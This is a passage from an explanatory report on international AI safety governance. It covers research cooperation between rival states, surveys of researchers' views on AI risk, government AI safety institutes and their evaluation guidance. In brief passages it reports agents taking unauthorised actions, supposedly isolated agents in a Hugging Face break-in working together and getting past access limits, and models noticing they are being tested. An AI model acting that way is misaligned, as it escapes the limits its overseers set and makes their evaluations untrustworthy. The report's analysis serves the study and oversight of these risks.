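| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Tests show that the agent is fit for its purpose before release |
| | Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands attempts to hijack it |
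| | Multi-agent stability | Agents working together do not set off wider failures |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Checks continue while the agent works |
| | Interruptibility | People can stop the agent in the middle of a task |
| | Legibility | People can understand what the agent is doing |
| | Human oversight | People supervise the agent and can overrule it |

Some of these principles are much easier to follow than others. Casper and colleagues find the most agreement on identity, where developers increasingly give agents their own credentials, but some popular agents still ignore the file a website's owner uses to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. Tools for detecting and correcting harmful behaviour are less mature, because most work only inside one company's system.

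The least settled subjects are multi-agent systems and the supply chains of models, tools and other components from which companies build agents. Casper and colleagues treat both as areas of continuing research. The Hugging Face break-in, in which supposedly isolated agents worked together, happened the month they published and supports their judgement on multi-agent systems.

Responsibility for agents is also spread among the model's developer, the company that deploys the agent, the cloud provider and the volunteers who maintain open-source components. None of them can make an agent safe alone, and a list of principles does not settle who must act when one of them fails to do so.

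### The case for sharing research with a rival

Both Singapore texts argue that some AI safety research is an "area of mutual interest", and they compare it to the way Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. An accident or attack involving one country's AI can harm people elsewhere and make the public wary of everyone's products, so competitors gain from preventing it and lose little by helping each other.

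The argument is strongest for something like a filter that removes weapons instructions and child abuse images from training data. No developer benefits from having this material in its data, and a filter is easy to share. Incident reports and agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk are also good examples.

The case for sharing is weaker for research that makes products more reliable. Casper and colleagues say that doubts about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to adopting AI agents. A company that solved these problems would have a considerable commercial advantage and might well prefer to keep the solution to itself. Casper and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim in their policy note that agreeing on research and sharing much of the results "serves every party at little to no competitive cost".

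Both texts base this argument on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a more careful analysis by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 co-authors. Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on this paper as well as the Singapore texts, so it is not an independent source. The paper starts with the history of other strategic technologies. In the early 1960s, for instance, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. An accidental explosion would have endangered both countries, and the devices were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons.

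American and Chinese scientists already collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety. Most American papers on the subject still have no foreign co-author.

Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about any proposed cooperation. Could it make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways? Could it help a rival catch up? Could it expose sensitive information, such as the weaknesses of a power grid? And could it give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in jointly written software?

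They then apply these questions to four kinds of work. Verification means checking whether a claim about an AI system is true. Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of AI systems.

| Kind of work | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposure of secrets | Chance to do harm |
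|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the most suitable area for cooperation because they mostly consist of common knowledge. Verification is also well suited because it usually confirms a claim about a system without improving the system or revealing much else about it. Infrastructure is riskier, since a computing cluster built for safety research can also train dangerous models. Evaluations can reveal expert knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations is harder but still worth considering, and they rate no risk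 in their table above moderate.

Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement and rated only the risks, deliberately leaving the benefits of each kind of cooperation for later work. This is a serious limitation, because the safest subjects may also be the least useful. Two governments that write down what both already know take almost no risk, but they may learn very little. Protocols can also become political, because states and companies have often used international standards to favour their own industries.

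The Singapore texts omit some of this caution. They cite Bucknall and colleagues when naming verification, risk-management standards and "risk evaluations" as promising areas for cooperation, although the paper places evaluations among the harder ones. They do limit the claim to "certain" work in these areas, but a policymaker who read only these texts would probably miss the distinction between evaluations and the other two.

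### Verifying a claim and sharing a dangerous test

Suppose an American developer announces that it has removed instructions for making pathogens from a model's training data, and the Chinese government wants to verify this. Scientists from both countries could develop a method for checking what data a model was trained on. An auditor both sides trust would run a shared filter over the data to check that it contained no such instructions, then use the method to check that the developer had trained the model on that data. The auditor would report only whether the claim passed both checks.

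Nobody can learn how to make a pathogen from the method itself, and it does not make either country's models more capable. The Open Skies Treaty worked on a similar principle. Its members let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

One side could still hide a flaw in the method that would let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. If inspectors have to visit a data centre, they may also learn about its equipment and security. The greater difficulty is that much of the science does not exist yet. Methods for verifying how much computing power a developer has used are at an early stage, and mathematical proofs do not work for language models or complex agents.

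Now suppose the two governments share their tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. A good test contains questions written by experts and the correct answers, so each side learns what the other's experts know. Testers also need techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and the other side can use these to improve its own models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raises its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A state that wanted a model to help it make weapons could also use the test to measure its progress.

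Governments have options between these two cases. They can share general testing software and keep the dangerous test questions private, or jointly test for less sensitive faults such as bias and false statements. Tegmark and colleagues suggested that if a country or company finds that criminals could misuse a new system on a global scale, it could warn others without revealing how it had drawn out the dangerous ability.

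### How much of a consensus is it?

The contributors agree on less than the title suggests. According to the official copy of the 2026 text, they express their views as individuals, and these do not necessarily reflect the views of their organisations. The presence of an OpenAI or Alibaba employee on the list therefore commits neither company. The IDAIS signatories each endorsed a finished statement, whereas these contributors attended an exchange and commented on a draft, from which the writers tried to distil points of broad agreement. The text does not explain how much support a topic needed or how objections were handled.

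Casper and colleagues present a list of priorities but acknowledge that "not all contributors agree" on how to prioritise the research. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the web page of the 2025 conference, gives "identifying and prioritising" research areas as a key goal. The exchanges have been much more successful at identifying research areas than at prioritising them.

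The main report covers 21 topics, spanning most branches of technical AI safety. Its note for policymakers is meant to identify the most urgent research, but it still draws on 16 of them. It leaves out honesty, cooperation between agents, mathematical guarantees, the study of how models work internally, and institutions for agents. This selection is the closest the text comes to ranking the topics, and Casper and colleagues neither mention nor defend it. The list would be little help to a funder who could afford only three projects.

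A broad list is easy to agree on because nobody has to give up a favourite subject. It can still show newcomers which problems are open, and help a Chinese and an American laboratory find a topic that colleagues on both sides already consider legitimate. The agreement also has some value because staff of so many competing companies accepted the same description of the problems, even if they would divide the funding differently.

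Casper and colleagues also doubt that a lack of research is the main problem. They write that developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with established methods, but that market incentives were too weak to make them do so. They consider the science on AI-generated abuse images fairly mature and see the main obstacle as getting companies to adopt common standards. The contributors therefore want rules that require developers to report more about their systems, although they call their text a scientific consensus and "not a policy document".

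Neither text obliges anyone to fund the research, sets a budget or assigns topics to particular institutes. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials describe the 2025 version as a "living document" and hope it will give countries a shared research roadmap and a common language for working together. They give no example of a funder or institute that changed its plans because of it. The clearest sign of continued interest is that Singapore held a second exchange, which Chinese companies attended.

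Even if research programmes closely matched the list, it would be difficult to show that the Singapore Consensus had influenced them. The 2025 Consensus started from the agendas of Britain's AI institute and leading developers, so these organisations could follow many of its priorities without changing their work. Better evidence would be a funder that moved money to a topic it had previously neglected and cited the Consensus as the reason. Funding programmes and secure test facilities depend on separate decisions by governments, companies and foundations.

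## How widely researchers share these views

A few hundred people, a tiny part of the field, wrote, advised on or signed the assessments, joint statements and research priorities. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found 165,226 people who had written AI papers posted to a single preprint server in just over four years. Nobody chose the few hundred to represent the rest, so their agreement doesn't show whether most researchers share their views. Surveys can help to answer that question, although the results depend heavily on who replies and how the questions are worded.

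### Whom the surveys reached

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues released it in January 2024, and a journal version followed in October 2025.

Later surveys used different groups of respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, wrote to a random sample of the authors they had found. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The institute's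 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth round.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | Share of those invited | Question about extreme harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading conferences and journals | about 15% | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or something as bad? |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 4,260 authors in 92 countries | about 4% | What one thing most worries you about AI? |
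| Saeri and colleagues | September to November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk in 37 countries | 20%, where known | How likely is each of 24 risks to cause a catastrophe by 2030? |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April and May 2026 | A standing panel | Not a random sample | None reported; asked how much AI will change society by 2040 |

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who decline hold the same views as those who reply, but that is hard to check. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggested that such surveys attract junior researchers and people keen to have their voices heard. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

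Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends it in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*. Her invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the extinction questions. Respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median probability of extinction as everyone else. This is good evidence that committed safety researchers did not inflate the median. It does not address Mitchell's point about the ethics conferences, because AI Impacts did not use their author lists to recruit respondents.

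The larger London survey is weaker in this respect. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The answers they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited.

### What researchers think possible and what worries them most

Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. But the two groups gave similar answers, with 47% of the first and 51% of the second giving a probability of at least 10%. The medians differ mainly because people tend to answer in round numbers.

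Wording can matter far more than that. An online critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), describes an experiment that the institute published in 2023. Respondents who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. When they had to answer in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The 5% from AI researchers is therefore a poor measure of the risk itself, but it does show that concern about extinction extends beyond a few campaigners.

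O'Donovan and colleagues distrust such questions because they think researchers are being used as forecasters and the answers don't show how uncertain and divided they are. They instead asked researchers to describe their greatest worry in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the alignment or control of AI. More named malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

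O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention extinction receives, but it is compatible with the earlier result. In the AI Impacts survey, 58% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes, yet 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Many researchers seem to regard a catastrophe as a real possibility without making it their main concern. The International AI Safety Report, which treats loss of control as one disputed risk among several, is fairly close to that position, while the IDAIS statements, which concentrate on extreme risks, are further from it.

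Support for safety research is much broader. Of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed, 70% wanted society to give it higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. They were divided on the pace of progress, with 35% saying that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 39% saying that faster progress would. On this evidence, the Singapore Consensus has more support among researchers than the open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence.

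The evidence is old, however. In 2023 the respondents expected nearly all of 39 listed tasks to be feasible for AI within ten years. Proving publishable mathematical theorems was one of the few exceptions, but AI systems were doing it by 2026. Researchers who have seen this progress might answer the other questions differently too.

### What expert panels expect now

The most alarming estimates came from the Delphi study, whose experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. They rated AI with dangerous capabilities the most likely to do so, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. Assuming practical and cost-effective countermeasures, they put both at 12%.

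Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy, so a very costly cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Specialists may be especially worried about their own subject, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be more concerned than their peers.

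Even these volunteers disagreed about the top concerns. When each chose three from the full list, the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in only 26.8% of answers. On severity, they disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. Misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power were among the hardest to judge, because there are no past cases from which to estimate a rate.

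In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts still thought an impact like electricity's was most likely, but they gave a 35% chance to a bigger one.

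The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panel members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defines the term roughly as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If the panel does agree, the median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Forecasting what the panel will believe is slightly different from forecasting what AI will do. The institute confused the two in its announcement of the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, which said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose that description.

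The panel's near-term forecasts look too cautious so far. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey had closed.

The superforecasters used to expect general intelligence later than AI experts did, but now expect it three years earlier. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. Early arrival would not necessarily be dangerous, and almost 70% of the superforecasters expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

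### Who publishes, and what is known about China

All these surveys cover Western researchers much better than Chinese ones. China produced 35.91% of the world's AI papers in 2025 and the United States 12.01%, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). Yet only about 300 of the London survey's respondents, or 8% of those who named a country, worked in China, and 79% of the Delphi experts were from Europe or North America.

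No large survey of Chinese AI researchers seems to exist, and the substitutes give mixed results. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities and found that 80% thought AI would do more good than harm. Existential risk ranked third among the students' concerns, behind surveillance and misinformation, and 60.7% believed that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment than other respondents.

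However, in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people who knew Chinese research circles reported widespread scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. One of them described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented". These interviews are second-hand evidence, and the evidence on students in Asia doesn't directly measure the views of Chinese researchers. So although the Chinese signatures on the joint statements show that some very senior scientists are worried, it is unclear how many of their colleagues are.

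It is harder to say who produces AI safety research, or what share of all AI papers it makes up. Current figures are scarce, and any count depends on the definition of safety research. Better data exist for the related field of research on bias in AI. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 389 papers with American authors, 79 with British authors and 60 each for China and Germany. India contributes the most of the under-represented regions, with 25 papers. If safety research is similarly distributed, China's lead in AI papers as a whole does not extend to safety research.

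Data on co-authorship are also incomplete. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) covers almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. China started far behind the United States and the European Union in papers written with foreign colleagues, but rivalled both by the end of the period. These figures are for AI in general, however, and stop five years ago. On safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that China is the main source of foreign co-authors for American papers, but it is unclear whether researchers in the two countries now write together more or less often than in 2021.

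### What the Geneva consultation can show

The UN received more than 1,500 submissions during a six-month consultation before its Geneva dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

The people and organisations who write to the UN select themselves, and self-selection can greatly distort results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an example from Harvard University. Before the event, the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question about extinction, and the median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Small changes to the question and more than two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but many people who go to such an event are presumably already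 worried.

The 1,500 submissions therefore cannot show what proportion of researchers, or of anyone else, puts safety first. Writers may also mean different things by "safety", such as protecting children or preventing loss of control. The submissions are better evidence of a difference between groups, since governments and other participants had different priorities in the same consultation.

### The same people on several lists

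Several people have worked on more than one of these efforts. The most prominent is Yoshua Bengio, who helps to lead the International AI Safety Report, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the Singapore Consensus and IDAIS. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the Safety Report, contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and Kwan Yee Ng helped to write both. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore contributed to the Singapore text and belongs to the UN panel. At least four of the panel's 40 members (Bengio, Teo and two senior advisers to the Safety Report) had a part in the Safety Report or the Singapore text.

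The surveys also involved some of the same people. At least ten people whom Saeri and colleagues name as co-authors or participants also worked on the 2026 Singapore text, and another co-author sits on the UN panel. One of the researchers who ran the AI Impacts survey contributed to the Singapore text too.

Agreement between two panels is stronger evidence when they reach their answers independently. If each panel is right four times out of five on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are independent, both will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, the odds are 16 to 1 that they are right. If the second panel only copies the first, they will always agree and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

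The three documents are partly independent of one another. Four members out of 40 is a modest overlap, and the UN panel reached bolder conclusions than the Safety Report on mental health and elections, so it was not copying. But the documents also share sources. The UN panel cites the Safety Report, both assessments use the same kind of measurements of the length of tasks that agents can complete, and the Singapore document describes itself as a "complement" to the Safety Report. If those measurements were wrong, all three documents could repeat the error even if they had no author in common.

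Tanner and colleagues report that participants at a July 2026 meeting of policy experts saw growing agreement about AI risks across international forums and attributed it partly to the two big assessments. That agreement may be useful for diplomacy, but it is not several independent confirmations of the same findings. A review by people who had no role in any of these documents and chose their own evidence would be a better check.

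### AI as a normal technology

Some well-informed researchers reject the picture of AI behind many of the warnings. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They think adoption is slower than invention, because companies, hospitals and governments have to reorganise their work before a new tool makes much difference. This would leave time to notice and correct problems. They expect people to stay in control through fairly ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access, and they would rather make society more resilient than restrict who may build powerful models.

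O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports this view, because researchers worried mostly about how people use AI and seldom about superintelligence. The survey shows that the outlook was common among researchers, at least in 2024, but a survey of worries cannot establish how fast AI will change society. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives more direct but mixed evidence. The experts most often expect AI to be a technology like electricity, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but they have considerable doubt, since they assign 35% to something bigger.

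The sceptics may disagree because they do not know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But the causation could run the other way, since people who find a subject unconvincing have little reason to study it. Ignorance also does not explain the scepticism of Narayanan, who was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report.

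The first of two better replies to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people are adopting AI unusually fast. The UN panel points out that electricity took decades to reach most households, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that trying a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a hospital's procedures around one, and they seem right about this.

The other reply, which is harder to answer, is that AI developers do not have to wait for hospitals if they can use AI to speed up their own research. When Grace and colleagues described this feedback loop to researchers, the median respondent thought the argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. The same researchers put the chance of dramatically faster technological progress at 20% within two years of AI surpassing people at every task, and at 80% within thirty years.

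The Hugging Face break-in also offers some support to each side. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on limits to what AI systems can reach, and OpenAI's agents got past such limits. But the remedy may still be ordinary security work done properly, and the Singapore writers think established methods could have prevented many recent incidents. The two groups also agree on the value of resilience, although they expect rather different futures. They would find it much harder to agree on the Venice proposal to let states stop a model's training until outside experts accept that it is safe, because that would be a drastic response to a remote danger if AI is a normal technology.

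## The network of government AI safety institutes

People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree that someone other than the developer should test it. Since November 2023, governments have set up bodies to do this, usually known as AI safety institutes, although several now have other names. Nine countries and the European Union cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

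### What an institute does

An institute's main job is to test frontier models, ideally before public release, and to tell its government what they can do. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives three reasons why governments should do this testing themselves. Developers' own safety research follows no common standard. Only governments can run tests that touch on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Governments also need to understand the technology better before they can make good rules for it.

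In April 2026, for example, the British institute tested whether a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In August the institute's testers caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory.

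Institutes also fund outside research, publish testing software and study how to make models safer. Most cannot order a developer to hand over a model or delay its release.

### Britain, the United States, the EU and Singapore

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Between them, its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Yoshua Bengio sits on its advisory board. It has tested frontier models since November 2023 but has no legal right to access them, so it depends on agreements with the companies.

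The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the center's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. In May 2026 the think tank IFP put the budget at $15 million. Either budget is small for a country with most of the leading AI developers.

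The American centre has good access to models. It signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing on revised terms. All these agreements are voluntary.

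The EU takes part through the European Commission's AI Office, which is a regulator as well as a tester. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. None of the other three bodies has comparable powers. But legal power over developers does not guarantee early access to their models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which is separate from the AI Office, began testing Mythos 5 only in September 2026, after months of talks and after Anthropic had released a newer version.

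Singapore's institute is a research centre at Nanyang Technological University with no regulatory powers. It focuses on practical questions, such as how to test a finished product and not just the model inside it. Kenya was a founding member of the Network but had no testing institute comparable to any of these, so membership does not show that a country can test a frontier model. No staff or budget figures for a Kenyan institute seem to be public.

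### How the Network works

The Network is based on a statement of intent that leaders issued in Seoul on 21 May 2024, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The American institute founded the Network, which started work in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy also backed the Seoul statement but take part only through the EU. Kenya is the only African member, and there are no members from Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East.

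Members usually meet alongside the big machine learning conferences, where they can also consult academics and companies. They have met in Vancouver, in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in July 2026, and they planned another meeting at the New Delhi summit. Some members have tested models together. Britain has coordinated the Network since December 2025. As coordinator, it leads the drafting of common guidance but cannot tell the other members what to do.

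At San Diego, the Network's members and outside researchers discussed automated tests of AI models. In February 2026 they published eight points of consensus and five open questions, listed in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that testers should state their purpose beforehand, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. They could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be.

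Three institutes then each wrote about one open question. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises their answers. Singapore's institute discussed how to build realistic tests of whole AI systems. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous material, such as test questions about biological weapons and successful methods for getting past safeguards. The French institute advised testers with little money to first identify which decision their results will inform, and to begin with cheap tests that show whether a closer look is worthwhile.

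### Why China is outside

No member seems to have published a reason for China's absence. One reason is that the Network grew out of a text agreed in Seoul that China did not sign. Another is probably that members are reluctant to share sensitive tests with a rival.

The American centre's statements come closest to giving a political reason for China's absence. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the centre said that in the Network it aims for practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". According to the NIST page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mission includes searching "adversary" systems for hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence. It has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese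 company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. It is hard to see how China could join a group whose founder treats Chinese models this way.

India is also outside the Network, although it endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul and hosted the 2026 summit. Without China and India, the Network can make only a limited claim to be international. Chinese testers can use its published guidance, but they had no part in writing it.

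### Dropping the word "safety"

The Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until the San Diego meeting. The UK government announced the new name in December 2025 and attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade publication MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*.

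Many people would see this as a retreat under American pressure, and the order of events supports that view. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that staff of the American institute had not been invited to that summit and that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings. Straight after the summit, Britain announced that its institute's name would change from "Safety" to "Security". The American institute dropped "Safety" from its name later that year, and then the Network did the same at a meeting hosted by the Americans.

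The kinder interpretation is that members chose to concentrate on what they could do together. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a longer-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable evaluation. This emphasis is practical because governments that favor AI regulation and those that oppose it both need to know whether a test result is reliable, and neither has to change its policy to find out.

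No public evidence shows that the United States demanded the new name. The other members most probably accepted it because a network without the United States would lose its link to the government closest to most frontier developers. They have continued safety research at home, and the British institute still studies misuse, loss of control and whether models behave as intended. But the Network now describes its purpose mainly as building trust and supporting the adoption of AI, and its published work since the name change has dealt more with measurement in general than with particular dangers.

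The partnership's name has changed, and so have American statements about it. Under President Biden, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of "working in lockstep with our allies". In February 2026 the renamed centre promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. Every government advocates for its own interests, but announcing this alongside a list of scientific agreements is unusual. The centre's mission now also includes ensuring American dominance of international standards and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, some of which are fellow members of the Network.

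### The first best practice document

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first *Best Practice* document, a guide to automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. The guide is for third-party evaluators, testers who are independent of the developer.

Suppose a hospital group in Nairobi hires a testing firm to find out whether a model can answer patients' questions. Under the guidance, the firm begins by writing down its objective, because the objective affects which tests to run and how to score them. Choosing the better of two models, for example, is a different task from deciding whether either is good enough to use.

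Next the firm defines exactly what it wants to measure. "Medical ability" is too vague, but the firm can test whether a model "gives correct answers to common questions from patients". If recognising an emergency and explaining a treatment are separate skills, each needs its own score. The firm must also check that its test measures the intended ability, a property evaluators call construct validity. A multiple-choice medical exam might fail this check, because patients do not offer the model four possible answers.

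The firm then looks for suitable tests. The Network assumes the firm will use existing ones, so the firm surveys public benchmarks and reads some of their questions. It should avoid benchmarks so easy that they can't distinguish between strong models, and be wary of any whose questions the models may have seen in training. Human scores help in interpreting results, since a score of 10% might be poor or impressive depending on how doctors do. The firm should also consider whether software can grade the answers fairly. The members warn that automatic grading can lead testers to measure what is easy to score.

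Before the main test, the firm has to draw out the model's full ability, a step known as capability elicitation. A model may do badly because of confusing instructions or a setting that gave it too little time to reason, so testers try different prompts and settings. However, if they keep adjusting these until the model does well on a particular set of questions, the score will overstate its performance on new ones.

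Network members call reusing the same questions at different stages of testing one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. To prevent it, they recommend dividing the questions into three separate groups. Testers explore with two to five questions, adjust the prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the questions, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final result. With 500 questions, they might use 5 for exploration, 375 for adjustment and 120 for the result.

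The precaution makes the result less precise. If the model answers 80% of the 120 final questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 87%, so the hospital could not confidently prefer a rival that scored 84%. The members ask testers to report this uncertainty. They also treat the percentage split as a rule of thumb, because the number of questions in each group matters more than the group's share of the total.

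When the firm runs the test, it should start with small trials to catch mistakes before the full run, and ask each question several times because a model's answers vary. It should also keep a full log of the questions, answers, settings and exact model version so that someone else can repeat the work. If an AI model grades the answers, people should check a sample of the grades.

The last task, debugging, continues throughout the run. Testers read transcripts to find out why a model failed or did suspiciously well. It may have misunderstood an instruction, refused a harmless question, found the answers online or noticed that it was in a test. A model that never mentions the test may still have recognised it, and the members acknowledge that there is no settled way yet to measure this. Testers can also compare early results with the developer's published scores to detect whether the company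 running the model is serving a weaker version without saying so.

An experienced evaluator would already know most of this. Much of it builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American guide, and NIST said in February that the emerging consensus reflected many of its centre's efforts. The document is more useful to newcomers, and to governments that want results from different countries to be comparable. It still has odd gaps. The glossary describes preregistration (fixing the test plan before collecting data) as best practice, but none of the steps includes it. Members agreed in February that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, but the July guidance does not explain how. The Nairobi hospital, for example, would need to know whether the model works in Swahili.

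### What the document leaves out

The document also excludes much of what governments most need to know about severe risks.

| Left out | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Tests of agents | What can the system do with tools over a long task? |
| Safeguard testing | Can an attacker get past the model's protections? |
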